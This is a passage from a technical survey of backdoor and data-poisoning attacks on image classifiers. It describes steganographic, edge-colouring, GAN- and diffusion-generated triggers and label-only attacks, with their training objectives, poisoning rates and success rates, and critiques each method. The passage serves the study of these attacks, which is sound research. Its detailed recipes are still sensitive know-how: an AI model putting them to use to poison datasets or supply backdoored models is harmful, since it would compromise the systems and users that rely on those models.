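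The earlier toy model of blurred and perturbed birds shows how much relabelling helps. In that model, a clear photograph of a frog scores −5, and a 95% probability of "bird" needs a total score of 3. If the training images are clear frogs labelled "bird", the model has to give the trigger a score of 8. Any similar frog with the trigger then also scores 3, so its probability of being classified as "bird" is 95%, compared with 12% after training on blurred birds and 88% after training on perturbed ones. Relabelling works better because the poisoned training images are the same kind of picture the attacker will use later.

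This advantage lets the attacker use a much fainter trigger. The wrong labels are a drawback if the attacker supplies only the data, but not if the attacker supplies the trained model, because the victim may never see the training images.

### Hiding a string in each photograph

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something ordinary, such as a photograph. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, used it for an attack now known as ISSBA, in which the attacker only supplies data. The attacker chooses a short string, such as the name of the target class, and trains two networks together. The encoder takes a photograph and the string and outputs a slightly altered photograph. The decoder takes the altered photograph and tries to recover the string. Training lowers

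2.0 × (ℓ2 size of the change) + 1.5 × LPIPS + 0.5 × (critic's score) + 1.5 × (error in the recovered string)

The first three terms keep the altered photograph close to the original. The critic is a third network, which learns to distinguish altered photographs from originals. With only these three terms, the encoder could do best by changing nothing. The last term prevents that, because the decoder can recover the string only if the encoder has put a readable signal into the photograph.

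The attacker then encodes the string into some of the training images and changes their labels to the target class. The perturbation differs from one photograph to the next, but it always encodes the same string in the same way, so the victim's model can learn to associate that signal with the label even though the victim never receives the decoder. To use the backdoor, the attacker runs any photograph through the same encoder.

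Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of each training set and trained a ResNet-18. The attack succeeded 99.5% of the time on 200 ImageNet classes and 100% of the time on photographs of 100 people. With a VGG-16, the rates were 98.6% and 100%. Poisoning 2% of the data was enough for a success rate above 95% on both datasets. Against models trained on clean data, the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%, which suggests that the trigger has no adversarial effect of its own. In *Imperceptible Backdoor Attack* (2022), Zhong, Qian and Zhang ran the released code at the same poisoning rate and measured success rates of 99.98% on GTSRB traffic signs and 99.88% on CelebA faces.

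Although the perturbation may be hard to see, a victim who opened the target class's folder would immediately notice the wrong labels. Each of the 200 ImageNet classes has 500 training images, so poisoning 10% of the set adds about 10,000 mislabelled images to one class's 500 correct ones. Even at 2%, mislabelled images outnumber correct ones by four to one.

ISSBA sets no fixed limit on the size of its perturbations. The largest change to a single pixel value was about 83 levels out of 255 on ImageNet and 91 on the faces, although the root-mean-square change was about 11 and 9 levels, respectively.

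Li and colleagues also tested whether each trigger works only on its own image by adding the perturbation made for one test image to another. The success rate fell to 23.3% on ImageNet but only to 98.1% on the faces. They suggest that faces are similar enough for a perturbation made for one to work on another. So on the face data, the model had learned something close to a shared trigger, even though the attacker used a different perturbation each time.

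An encoder trained on faces still gave a success rate of 99.4% on ImageNet, and one trained on ImageNet gave 99.5% on faces. The backdoors also worked on at least 99.9% of images that were only random noise before the attacker added the string, so the models respond to the string regardless of what the picture shows.

### Colouring the edges

*Poison Ink*, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), also requires only that the attacker can supply data. An ordinary edge detector maps the outlines of the objects in a photograph, and the attacker fills them with one chosen colour, by default green (RGB 80, 160, 80). A U-Net, the injection network, then hides the coloured map in the photograph.

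Zhang and colleagues chose outlines because a coloured outline still follows the car after the victim flips or crops a photograph of it.

As in ISSBA, a second network has to recover the hidden signal. Write x for the original, x′ for the altered photograph, p for the coloured map, b for a blank map and R for the recovery network. The two networks together lower

‖R(x′) − p‖₂ + λ‖R(x) − b‖₂

along with a penalty on the difference between x′ and x and a discriminator that tries to spot altered pictures. The first term makes the outlines recoverable. The second stops R from finding coloured outlines in clean photographs. Between the two networks, a further step randomly crops, resizes, flips and rotates the altered picture, so the injection network has to hide a signal that survives these changes. The attacker keeps only the injection network.

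With 10% of the training data poisoned, Zhang and colleagues report these success rates:

| Dataset | Victim's network | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | 99.92% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 99.89% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNeXt | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | 99.76% |
| VGG-Face (500 people) | VGG-19 | 99.44% |
| GTSRB (13 classes) | VGG-19 | 98.63% |
| ImageNet (100 classes) | VGG-19 | 98.48% |

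Attack success rates in the main comparison of datasets and networks range from 98.63% to 100%. The slightly lower ImageNet figure comes from a separate test in which the victim trained on randomly transformed images. The differences are small. The 98.63% comes from the traffic-sign test set, which has only 293 images, and the trigger failed on four of them.

When the victim trained without the extra transformations, the outlines survived rotation better than shrinking. Rotating the CIFAR-10 test pictures by 15 degrees left the success rate at 96.24%, but shrinking them and padding the border lowered it to 39.82%. Shrinking a 32 × 32 pixel picture may blur outlines that are only a pixel or two wide.

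Zhang and colleagues' tests also show that relabelling cannot make an attack work if the model fails to detect the trigger. An older attack they tested hides a message in the lowest bit of the pixel values, which changes each value by at most 1. It succeeded 97.32% of the time on ImageNet but only 14.93% on CIFAR-10, where they suggest the network treats the pattern as random noise. Image size may also matter, because their ImageNet pictures have 49 times as many pixel values, so a network can add up far more of these tiny changes.

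### One training trigger, many test triggers

ISSBA and Poison Ink poison the training set with many different perturbations, whereas *Lilith* (Feng, Su and colleagues, 2026), a more recent data-only attack, uses only one. The attacker uses a surrogate model to look for a trigger whose images form a tight cluster in the model's internal features, well inside the region for the target class. They then poison the training set with that trigger and attack with related triggers that the victim's model has never seen, chosen because they fall in the same region of the surrogate's features.

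On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, poisoning 1% of the training set (500 relabelled images) gave a success rate of 99.5% with the original trigger and 97.1% with the unseen ones. With 250 images (0.5%), the rates were 97.5% and 92.8%. Across five datasets and five networks, also at 0.5%, the original trigger worked between 93.6% and 99.0% of the time.

New triggers succeed far more often when they differ from the original only in directions that Feng and colleagues' method allows. Random variants within those directions succeeded 75.0% of the time on average, and screening them with the surrogate raised the rate to 93.5%. Variants outside those directions succeeded 10.1% of the time. A backdoor trained on one trigger can therefore respond to a whole family of patterns, which may also explain why perturbations made for one face worked on another in ISSBA.

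### Changing pixel values by at most 1

Zhong and colleagues assume a stronger attacker, who runs a paid training service. The victim uploads a dataset and chooses the network, and the service returns a trained model. The attacker can therefore train the classifier and the trigger generator together. Success rates in this setting measure what an attacker who controls training can build into a model, not how poisoned images affect a model that someone else trains.

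Their trigger changes each pixel value by −1, 0 or +1. A generator that outputs the changes directly would produce fractions such as 0.4, and rounding to whole pixel values would wipe many of them out. Instead, a U-Net outputs two probabilities for each value, one for lowering it and one for raising it. The attack then draws a random number n between 0 and 1:

- if n is below the probability of lowering, the value falls by 1
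- if n is above 1 minus the probability of raising, the value rises by 1
- otherwise the value stays the same

For example, if the probability of lowering a value is 0.1 and the probability of raising it is 0.3, a draw of 0.05 lowers the value, 0.80 raises it and 0.50 leaves it unchanged. The rule's output changes in jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for training. Zhong and colleagues first train a small network to imitate the rule, then pass the gradient through that network instead.

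The generator and classifier then train on a loss that favours correct labels for clean images and target labels for triggered ones. A second term counts the changed values, and its weight doubles every 20 passes through the data. A third term pulls the classifier's internal features for triggered images towards the average for genuine images of the target class, so the backdoor leaves less trace in the model.

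The attack succeeded 99.87% of the time on traffic signs and 99.96% on CelebA. It changed about 0.7% of the values in a traffic-sign picture and 2.2% in a face, so the abstract's figure of under 1% holds only for the signs. In a 128 × 128 pixel picture, 0.7% is roughly 360 values, and the ℓ2 norm of the change is about 19. Turner and colleagues allowed an ℓ2 norm of 300 on pictures with a sixteenth as many pixels.

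The lowest-bit attack also changes pixel values by at most 1, and it failed on CIFAR-10. Zhong and colleagues' attack probably does better partly because they train the classifier to detect the changes while the generator learns where to put them. But their images are also larger than those in CIFAR-10, and the lowest-bit attack did work on large images, so these results don't show how much each cause contributes.

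### A trigger that works on only one image

Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, also give the attacker full control of training. Their aim is a separate trigger for every image that fails on every other image, so that a defender who recovers one trigger can't use it to test the model. An autoencoder g takes a photograph and outputs a pattern, which the attack mixes into the photograph through a mask. Write B(x, g(x)) for photograph x with its own trigger, c for the target class and y for the correct label. The classifier f should satisfy

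f(B(x, g(x))) = c

f(B(x, g(x′))) = y for any other photograph x′

Each time a training image is used, the attack randomly chooses one of three versions of it. With probability 0.1, the image carries the trigger generated for it and the target label. With probability 0.1, it carries a trigger generated for another image and keeps its correct label, which teaches the classifier to respond to a trigger only when it matches the image. Otherwise, the image is clean.

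The generator could still output nearly the same pattern for every image, which would make this rule impossible to satisfy. A diversity loss discourages it:

‖x − x′‖ / ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖

If two photographs are 1,000 apart and their trigger patterns are 10 apart, the loss is 100. If the patterns are 500 apart, the loss is 2. Nguyen and Tran found that without this loss, the generator produces the same trigger for every image.

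| Dataset | Accuracy on clean images | Success with own trigger | Accuracy with another image's trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.54% | 99.54% | 95.25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.65% | 99.32% | 88.16% |
| GTSRB | 99.27% | 99.84% | 96.80% |

On CIFAR-10, a trigger made for a different image causes an error at most 11.84% of the time, and the model misclassifies about 5% of clean images even without a trigger. ISSBA, by contrast, isn't trained to make triggers fail on other images, and on faces, a trigger made for a different image worked almost as well as the image's own.

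The attack chooses images at random again on every pass, with a probability of 0.1, so an image that is clean in one pass may carry a trigger in the next. After 100 passes, only about one image in 40,000 would never have carried its own trigger. A person who supplies a fixed dataset can't change which images carry triggers between passes, so the probability of 0.1 is not equivalent to a poisoning rate of 10%. Nguyen and Tran also set no limit on the norm of the pattern.

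### LIRA's two-level objective

Doan, Lao and colleagues (2021), in *LIRA*, train the generator and the classifier together too, but keep the perturbation within a strict ℓ∞ limit. The generator g, an autoencoder or a U-Net with parameters ξ, produces a perturbation for each image:

T_ξ(x) = x + g_ξ(x), with ‖g_ξ(x)‖∞ ≤ ε

The classifier f has parameters θ, and η(y) is the label that the attacker wants for an image whose correct label is y. With a single target class, η(y) is always that class. The attack looks for

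min over θ of Σ [ α L(f_θ(x), y) + β L(f_θ(T_ξ*(x)), η(y)) ]

subject to ξ* = arg min over ξ of Σ L(f_θ(T_ξ(x)), η(y))

The sums run over the training images. The inner problem, on the second line, is to find the generator whose triggers work best on a given classifier. The outer problem, on the first line, is to find a classifier that labels clean images correctly and gives the attacker's label to images carrying the triggers that work best on it. Doan and colleagues set both weights, α and β, to 0.5.

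LIRA trains both its generator and its classifier to lower the loss on triggered images, as COMBAT does. In adversarial training, by contrast, the two optimization problems have opposing objectives. Doan and colleagues compare their method to a GAN, although LIRA does not train its two networks against each other.

Solving the inner problem fully for every small change in θ would take far too long, so the attack approximates it in two stages:

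1. The classifier trains for one full pass on clean images and on triggered images from the current generator. Meanwhile, a copy of the generator learns from the changing classifier. At the end of the pass, the copy replaces the generator. The attack repeats this 50 times.
2. The generator then stays fixed, and only the classifier continues to train on clean and triggered images.

Keeping the generator fixed during each pass makes training more stable. If both networks changed at every step, the loss on triggered images could quickly drop to nearly zero while the classifier still performed poorly on clean ones. The second stage is needed because the classifier takes much longer to train than the generator. The classifier reaches full accuracy within a few passes on MNIST but takes several hundred on the other datasets.

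Doan and colleagues report success rates of 100% on MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Tiny-ImageNet. In *Supplementary Materials for LIRA*, Doan, Lao and colleagues set the perturbation limit ε to 0.005 on all four datasets and found that the attack was still nearly perfect at 0.002. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.005 is about 1.3 levels out of 255, and 0.002 is about half a level. An ordinary image file stores whole levels, so rounding could completely erase the smaller perturbation. Zhong and colleagues designed their random draws to avoid this problem. The success rate at ε = 0.002 may therefore apply only to an attacker who can feed unrounded numbers straight into the model.

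In LIRA, unlike in COMBAT, the attacker gives the victim the same classifier that was trained with the generator. LIRA's 100% success rate therefore doesn't measure how well the triggers would work if the attacker could only add them to a dataset.

### Triggers from GANs

*Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Salem, Wen and colleagues, 2020) replaces the discriminator in a GAN with the classifier under attack. The generator takes a list of random numbers and outputs a small patch, which the attacker places at one of several positions in an image. In the conditional version, the generator also takes the desired label as an input and produces a patch for that label. The classifier trains on clean and patched images, while the generator learns to make patches that cause the classifier to output the attacker's chosen label. Both networks again lower the same loss, so they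 don't compete as the networks in a GAN normally do.

The attack succeeded about 100% of the time on MNIST, CelebA and CIFAR-10, and the attacker could target any class. On MNIST, the conditional version needed patches on 30% of the data to reach 100%, and it succeeded less often when less of the data was patched. A 5 × 5 pixel patch was large enough. On CIFAR-10, a trigger covering the whole image worked every time when the attacker blended it in at 10% strength, which changes a pixel value by at most 25.5 levels.

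Salem and colleagues also tested an attacker who only supplies data. They trained the generator together with a CIFAR-10 classifier, then turned the generator's coloured patches grey and added them to relabelled MNIST digits. The attack succeeded 100% of the time on a separate model trained on these digits, and the poisoning rate could be reduced to about 10%. The triggers therefore also work on a model that wasn't trained together with the generator.

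Salem and colleagues also tested a simpler attack without a generator. They filled the patches with random values, drawing new ones for each image, and this also succeeded about 100% of the time on all three datasets, so the high success rate can't be attributed to the generator. The advantage of the conditional generator is that patches for different target classes can share positions, whereas random patches need a separate set of positions for each class.

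In *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020) use a GAN to make the style of the whole picture the trigger. They train a CycleGAN, which learns to translate between two collections of images without matching pairs. One generator turns ordinary pictures into sunset scenes and another turns sunset scenes back, while two discriminators judge whether the results look real. The generators are also trained so that translating a picture to sunset and back returns the original, which keeps them from replacing the objects in it. Any photograph in this sunset style then activates the backdoor.

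The attacker also controls training, which lets them stop the model from learning a simpler trigger than the intended one. After a first round of poisoning, the model often responds to any purplish tint. Cheng and colleagues find the neurons that react most to the trigger, train an autoencoder to alter clean pictures so that they activate those neurons, and retrain the model on the altered pictures with their correct labels. They repeat this until they can no longer find a simple feature that sets off the backdoor.

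The attack was tested on 200 images for each of nine models. It succeeded 97.8% to 98.5% of the time on CIFAR-10, 98.9% to 99.9% on GTSRB and 99.0% on ImageNet, but only 85.2% and 92.0% on two face recognition models. These figures are from the first round of poisoning, and later rounds changed the CIFAR-10 and GTSRB results only slightly.

The sunset style alone causes many errors. Unpoisoned CIFAR-10 models classified only 55% to 61% of the sunset pictures correctly, compared with over 91% of the originals. But as with Invisible Poison, the generator never uses the target class, so the style alone is unlikely to produce the attacker's label. If the errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, each class would receive about 5% of the pictures. Unless the chosen target attracted most of the errors, nearly all of the attack's success on CIFAR-10 comes from the poisoned training.

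### Success rates and attacker access

| Attack | Attacker controls | Images with a trigger | Limit on the change | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (ISSBA) | Data | 10% | None | 99.5–100% |
| Zhang and colleagues (Poison Ink) | Data | 10% | None | 98.48–100% |
| Feng and colleagues (Lilith), CIFAR-10 | Data | 1% | Bounded; about 27 levels on average | 99.5% |
| Salem and colleagues, ready-made generator, MNIST | Data | About 10% | Patch size only | 100% |
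| Salem and colleagues, joint training | Data and training | 30% on MNIST | Patch size only | About 100% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Data and training | All, alongside clean copies | 1 level per value | 99.87–99.96% |
| Nguyen and Tran | Data and training | 10% on each pass | None | 99.32–99.84% |
| Doan and colleagues (LIRA) | Data and training | All, alongside clean copies | ε = 0.005 | 100% |
| Cheng and colleagues | Data and training | — | None | 85.2–99.9% |

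The success rates are too close to rank the methods, and a plain relabelled patch does just as well. In tests by Li and colleagues, the patch succeeded 99.7% of the time on ImageNet, slightly ahead of ISSBA, and 100% of the time on faces, level with ISSBA. Zhong and colleagues measured 100% for a patch on both of their datasets. When the attacker can relabel a tenth of the data, a generator makes the trigger fainter or more varied but can barely raise the success rate.

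The second column matters more. Recent work distinguishes attackers who only supply data from those who also control training. Feng and colleagues exclude joint training from their data-only setting, and *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) reports LIRA separately from its main comparison because the usual poisoning rate doesn't apply to it. *Lite-BD*, a 2026 paper on cleaning inputs, tests against both Poison Ink and LIRA, although only Poison Ink threatens someone who trains their own model on data from strangers.

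## Diffusion models and triggers drawn from natural features

Most of the attacks so far start with a finished photograph and add something to it. In *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion*, Souri, Bansal and colleagues (2024) instead generate new pictures that already suit the attack. InvLBA, which Xiang, Zhao and colleagues present in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, puts the trigger into the codes from which a model generates training pictures. In *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) leave every training picture unchanged. They find a feature that some pictures already share and relabel those pictures.

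| Attack | Training images | Training labels | Images at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souri and colleagues | Newly generated, then slightly perturbed | Correct | Photograph with a small patch |
| Xiang and colleagues (InvLBA) | Generated from altered codes | Correct | Photograph regenerated with the trigger |
| Xu and colleagues | Unaltered | Some changed to the target class | Photograph redrawn by a generator |

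Xu and colleagues call their attack "clean-image", which is easily confused with "clean-label". It is a dirty-label attack that someone hired to label another person's photographs could carry out.

### How a diffusion model makes an image

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. Training mixes a real picture x₀ with random noise ε:

x_t = √α_t · x₀ + √(1 − α_t) · ε

As the step number t increases, α_t falls from close to 1 to close to 0, and the picture goes from almost clean to almost pure noise. A network learns to estimate the noise from x_t and t.

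To generate a picture, the model starts with pure noise and works backwards. At each step, the network's noise estimate ε̂ gives a guess at the finished picture:

x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε̂) / √α_t

The early guesses are poor, so the model doesn't stop there. It mixes the guess with the estimated noise again, in the proportions for the next, slightly cleaner step:

x_{t−1} = √α_{t−1} · x̂₀ + √(1 − α_{t−1}) · ε̂

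Souri and colleagues also print α_t in this last formula, but that would return x_t, so they presumably mean the value of α for the next step.

For example, suppose a pixel value is 1.1 at a step where α_t is 0.36, and the network estimates its noise as 0.925. The guess for the clean pixel value is (1.1 − 0.8 × 0.925) / 0.6 = 0.6. If α is 0.64 at the next step, the new value is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.925 = 1.035. Real models usually take smaller steps.

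A GAN turns a latent code into an image in one pass. A diffusion model takes many steps and estimates the finished image at each one, so an attacker can check the estimate and adjust the image before it is finished.

### Steering the generation towards better poison

Souri and colleagues build on Sleeper Agent, whose trigger never appears in the training set. Suppose the target class is "bird" and the attacker will later put a patch on pictures of trucks. Training on a correctly labelled bird should then change the model's parameters in the same way as training on a patched truck labelled "bird". The gradient of the loss gives the direction of the change, so Sleeper Agent perturbs the bird to lower

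1 − (g₁ · g₂) / (‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖)

where g₁ is the gradient from the poisoned bird and g₂ the gradient from patched trucks labelled "bird". The result is 0 if the two point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. For a model with two parameters and gradients of (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04.

Some photographs are much better starting points for this than others. Souri and colleagues therefore generate starting points, which they call base samples, and steer the diffusion model by changing its noise estimate at every step:

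ε̂ = ε_θ(x_t, t) + s · ∇ℓ(x̂₀)

Here ε_θ is the network's estimate, ℓ is a loss computed on the current guess, ∇ℓ is the gradient of that loss (how it changes with each value of x_t), and s sets the strength of the gradient term. The model removes whatever ε̂ contains, so adding the gradient makes it also remove whatever raises the loss.

The method uses two losses. The loss from an ordinary classifier keeps the picture looking like a bird. The gradient-matching loss from Sleeper Agent is applied at a very low strength, because a higher strength would spoil the picture or turn it into a truck.

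Sleeper Agent then perturbs each generated bird image by up to 16/255 per pixel value. The attacker generates more images than needed, keeps those with the lowest loss and replaces randomly chosen bird images in the training set with them. The perturbation limit is measured from a generated image, so the victim has no original photograph to compare the poisoned image with.

The table gives success rates for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The trigger is an 8 × 8 pixel patch, and the test images all come from one source class. Each rate is an average over ten pairs of classes.

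| Attack | 25 poisoned images | 50 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | 0.85% | 0.98% |
| *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* | 1.09% | 1.27% |
| Sleeper Agent | 13.44% | 29.11% |
| Sleeper Agent with guided base images | 35.28% | 47.71% |

Twenty-five guided images, or 0.05% of the training set, worked better than 50 ordinary ones, but the backdoor still failed more than half the time. On ImageNet, 100 guided images raised the success rate from 3.50% to 14.00%.

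These results don't show how much of the gain comes from guidance, because discarding the weaker images also helps. Applying the same filter to unguided generated images would separate the two effects. In another test, 50 guided images raised the success rate of the attack in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* from 1.54% to 17.58%. This suggests the images are useful beyond Sleeper Agent, but Souri and colleagues had generated them with Sleeper Agent's loss, so the images may have retained some of its effect.

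The gain also depends on the victim's network. With 50 images made for a ResNet-18, the success rate rose from 15.74% to 39.64% on a ResNet-34, but only from 11.20% to 12.62% on a VGG11. Training settings probably matter too, since Sleeper Agent almost stopped working when Jin and colleagues changed them. Mixup, a common augmentation that averages pairs of training pictures and their labels, cut the success rate of 50 guided images from 47.71% to 24.40%.

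Yang and colleagues reached a 95.72% success rate with 20 poisoned images and a fixed checkerboard trigger, without a diffusion model or surrogate. Their task is easier in one respect, because the trigger appears in the poisoned images and covers the whole test image. Souri and colleagues' patch covers only a sixteenth of the image and never appears in the victim's training data.

Souri and colleagues also checked whether the generated images fit their labels. They mixed 500 guided base images with 500 real CIFAR-10 images and asked people to classify them, without saying which were which. The annotators chose the intended class for 96.8% of the generated images and 93% of the real ones. The generated images may have scored higher because the classifier loss favours typical examples of a class. The test used the images before Sleeper Agent perturbed them, so it doesn't show whether people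 would notice anything odd about the finished poison.

### Existing attacks on generated training images

InvLBA targets people who have too few photographs and use a diffusion model to make more. In its experiments, the training set starts with 30 to about 100 photographs per class, and Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator, makes four variations of each photograph. The attacker poisons 20% of the target class, choosing only from the generated images, and keeps the labels correct.

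Xiang and colleagues first tried existing attacks in this setting. The table compares the attacks' success rates when the training set contains only original photographs and when it also contains generated images. Each of the first three datasets is a sample of 100 images per class from a larger set.

| Dataset | Classes | COMBAT, originals | COMBAT, with generated | NARCISSUS, originals | NARCISSUS, with generated | InvLBA |
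|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 sample | 10 | 10.77% | 8.77% | 6.93% | 6.40% | 98.27% |
| ImageNet sample | 10 | 40.89% | 14.89% | 14.89% | 12.44% | 72.44% |
| CelebA sample | 8 | 44.77% | 17.31% | 73.20% | 75.20% | 97.56% |
| Caltech-101 | 102 | 0.31% | 0.89% | 19.53% | 0.26% | 53.15% |
| Cars | 196 | 21.36% | 0.88% | 4.89% | 4.64% | 39.91% |
| Pets | 37 | 18.08% | 4.40% | 32.44% | 11.15% | 69.12% |
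| Mean | | 22.70% | 7.86% | 25.31% | 18.35% | 71.74% |

COMBAT, Huynh and colleagues' generator attack, loses about two-thirds of its average success on generated images. But both older attacks were already weak on the original photographs. COMBAT reached 97.73% with 2,500 poisoned images in the full CIFAR-10 training set, but 10.77% in this test, where 20% of the target class is 20 images. On CIFAR-10, the small dataset and the low number of poisoned images therefore matter far more than the switch to generated images.

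The 46.43% improvement reported in the abstract is the difference in percentage points between InvLBA's mean and the 25.31% for NARCISSUS without generated images. InvLBA's mean is 53.39 points higher than the result for NARCISSUS with generated images.

### A sensitivity measure for generated images

To explain the weaker results, Xiang and colleagues define adversarial perturbation sensitivity, or APS:

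APS = E[ f_c(x + P(x)) ]

Here x is an image of the target class c, P(x) is the change that adds the trigger, and f_c is the probability that a clean model gives to class c. The name is confusing because a high value means the model still recognises the image despite the change. Such an image should work poorly as poison, according to the hard-to-learn principle of Turner and colleagues.

The formal argument uses a theorem by Yu and colleagues that puts an upper limit on a backdoor's error. APS is one term in that limit, and Xiang and colleagues argue that it is the only one that depends on whether the images are real or generated. However, a higher limit only allows for more failures and doesn't show that they will happen.

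| Dataset | Existing attacks, originals | Existing attacks, generated | InvLBA, generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet sample | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Pets | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

The measurements support the explanation only weakly. On Pets, APS rises by just 0.01 with generated images, yet COMBAT's success rate falls from 18.08% to 4.40%. On the ImageNet sample, InvLBA has both a higher APS and a much higher success rate than existing attacks have on original photographs. APS may contribute to the differences, but something else must account for most of them.

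### Putting the trigger in the latent code

Stable Diffusion contains an autoencoder, and its diffusion steps work on the short codes instead of pixels. The encoder gives the code for a photograph directly, so the attacker can skip the slow search that a GAN requires. InvLBA adds noise to the code, as in ordinary diffusion, and then changes the noisy code z_t:

z′_t = (1 + w) · z_t + b

The numbers in w and b are the trigger, and they are the same for every image. To find them, the attacker decodes the altered code into a picture, passes it to a surrogate classifier and adjusts w and b until the classifier outputs the target class. Running every denoising step would make this training impractical, so the attacker uses the model's one-step estimate of the denoised code.

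When making the poison, the attacker also limits how far each number in the code can move. Suppose one number is 0.80, with w = 0.05 and b = −0.02. The altered value is 1.05 × 0.80 − 0.02 = 0.82. If the limit is 0.01, the attack cuts this to 0.81. The remaining denoising steps then run as usual, and the decoder produces the picture. As with the GAN attack, a limit on the code does not determine how much the pixels change.

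Xiang and colleagues add the trigger partway through denoising, when the image's rough layout has formed but later steps can still smooth the trigger over. The victim's training set contains clean generated images in every class, so a generated look doesn't predict the target label. In the GAN attack, only the poisoned images had that look.

InvLBA also worked on networks other than its ResNet-18 surrogate. Its success rates on the CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CelebA samples were 74.09%, 70.33% and 76.33% against MobileNetV2, and 84.91%, 50.00% and 98.19% against a small vision transformer.

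These figures lack a test on models trained without poison. The attacker trains the trigger against a fixed classifier, as Luo and colleagues did, without COMBAT's penalty for fooling clean models. The APS values are somewhat reassuring, because a clean model gives triggered images of the target class a probability of only 0.38 or 0.23 for that class, so the trigger evidently doesn't push the model strongly towards it. But Xiang and colleagues report APS for only two datasets, and the success rates near 98% come from two others.

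The low APS values are also odd because training w and b on every class, including the target class, should make the target class easier to recognise and so raise APS. Perhaps the limit on the code and the later denoising steps remove much of what the surrogate responded to.

### Could people find the poisoned image?

Xiang and colleagues recruited 20 people and told them what backdoor triggers typically look like. The participants then tried to pick the one poisoned image from each group of five. There were 200 groups for each of three datasets.

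| Dataset | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 sample | 80.78% |
| ImageNet sample | 80.43% |
| Cars | 79.45% |
| Mean | 80.22% |

Someone who guessed at random would be wrong 80% of the time, so the participants did no better than chance. This is a stricter test than the one by Souri and colleagues, because participants had to look for the trigger itself. It is also better evidence than Turner and colleagues' own inspection of their images. However, a victim who looks through a whole class sees many poisoned images together, which might make a shared pattern easier to notice than in a group with one poisoned image.

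### A diffusion model that adds the trigger by itself

An attacker could also poison the image generator and let the victim make the poisoned images. In *Data-Chain Backdoor*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) train a diffusion model on a dataset in which every target-class image has a trigger. The model learns the trigger as part of the class, so it generates correctly labelled images that contain the trigger from ordinary captions. When the diffusion model was trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate on the victim's classifier ranged from about 60% to nearly 100%, depending on the trigger.

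Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on images with COMBAT triggers gave only 2.5%. Lu and colleagues suggest three reasons: the pretrained model does not easily learn fine new patterns, its autoencoder loses them, and the denoising steps treat them as noise. They therefore designed a version of COMBAT whose trigger survives blurring and is the same on every image. These problems don't explain why COMBAT did badly in Xiang and colleagues' tests, where the attacker adds the trigger after the generator has finished.

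### Using a feature that the photographs already have

An attacker who can change only labels needs a trigger that some training pictures already contain. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (Rong, Shen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of photographs taken on cloudy days. If the attacker labels them all "bird", the model may learn that clouds mean "bird".

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the feature is a weighted sum of the pixel values in the bottom right 3 × 3 square, with random weights. The attacker relabels the 5% of training images with the highest sums. At test time, the attacker slightly changes the square in another picture to raise its sum. This worked 48.2% of the time on a ResNet20. Pictures that already had a high sum activated the backdoor 89.9% of the time without any change.

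Those natural activations are a problem for the attacker. If 5% of ordinary pictures have the feature and the model misclassifies most of them, its accuracy could fall by about 4 percentage points, and a victim might notice. Relabelling fewer images reduces this loss but usually weakens the backdoor.

Xu and colleagues look for a feature that a model can learn from far fewer wrong labels. They set three requirements:

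- Existence: the feature must already occur in the training images.
- Separability: a model must be able to distinguish images with the feature from images without it easily.
- Irrelevancy: the feature must not interfere with recognising what the picture shows.

### How C-InfoGAN searches for the feature

Their network, C-InfoGAN, has three parts. The generator G takes a photograph x, its label y and a switch c, which is 0 or 1, and redraws the photograph as x̂ = G(x, c, y). The discriminator D judges whether a picture is real, and the recogniser Q tries to work out from the redrawn picture whether the switch was on. They train on

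min over G and Q, max over D of E[log D(x, y)] + E[log(1 − D(x̂, y))] − λE[log Q(c | x̂, y)]

The first two terms are those of an ordinary GAN, with the label added. They promote existence by pushing the redrawn pictures to look like real ones. The third term promotes separability, because G can lower it by making the two settings look clearly different. Before multiplying by λ, this term is about 0.69 if Q can only guess, and about 0.01 if Q gives the correct setting a probability of 99%.

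To achieve irrelevancy, training sets the switch at random, independently of the label, and gives every part of the network the label. The switch is then unlikely to make a truck look like a bird, and G can use it for variation within a class. The switch mostly came to represent a particular colour on colour photographs and stroke thickness on handwritten digits.

In the conference version of the paper, Xu and colleagues say that this design ensures the three properties. In a revised version, they say only that it encourages them, which is more accurate because real GANs don't reach the ideal outcome that the theory assumes.

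After training, the attacker uses Q to score the real photographs outside the target class:

s(x, y) = Q(1 | x, y) − Q(0 | x, y)

If Q gives a photograph probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the photograph scores 0.8. The attacker changes the labels of the highest-scoring photographs to the target class. To activate the backdoor later, the attacker puts any photograph through G with the switch on. G also needs the photograph's true label, which the attacker can usually tell by looking at it.

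### Success with 225 wrong labels

On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues report a success rate of 97.9% at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, with accuracy falling by less than 1 point. In the conference version, the poisoning rate is 0.5% of each source class. In the revised version, it is 0.5% of all images outside the target class, or 225 of 45,000. The total is the same under both definitions, but the second allows some classes to contribute more images than others.

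The same work also gives 100% for the same dataset and rate, in a table that tests the three requirements. The two figures presumably come from different runs. In that table, the researchers remove one part of the method at a time:

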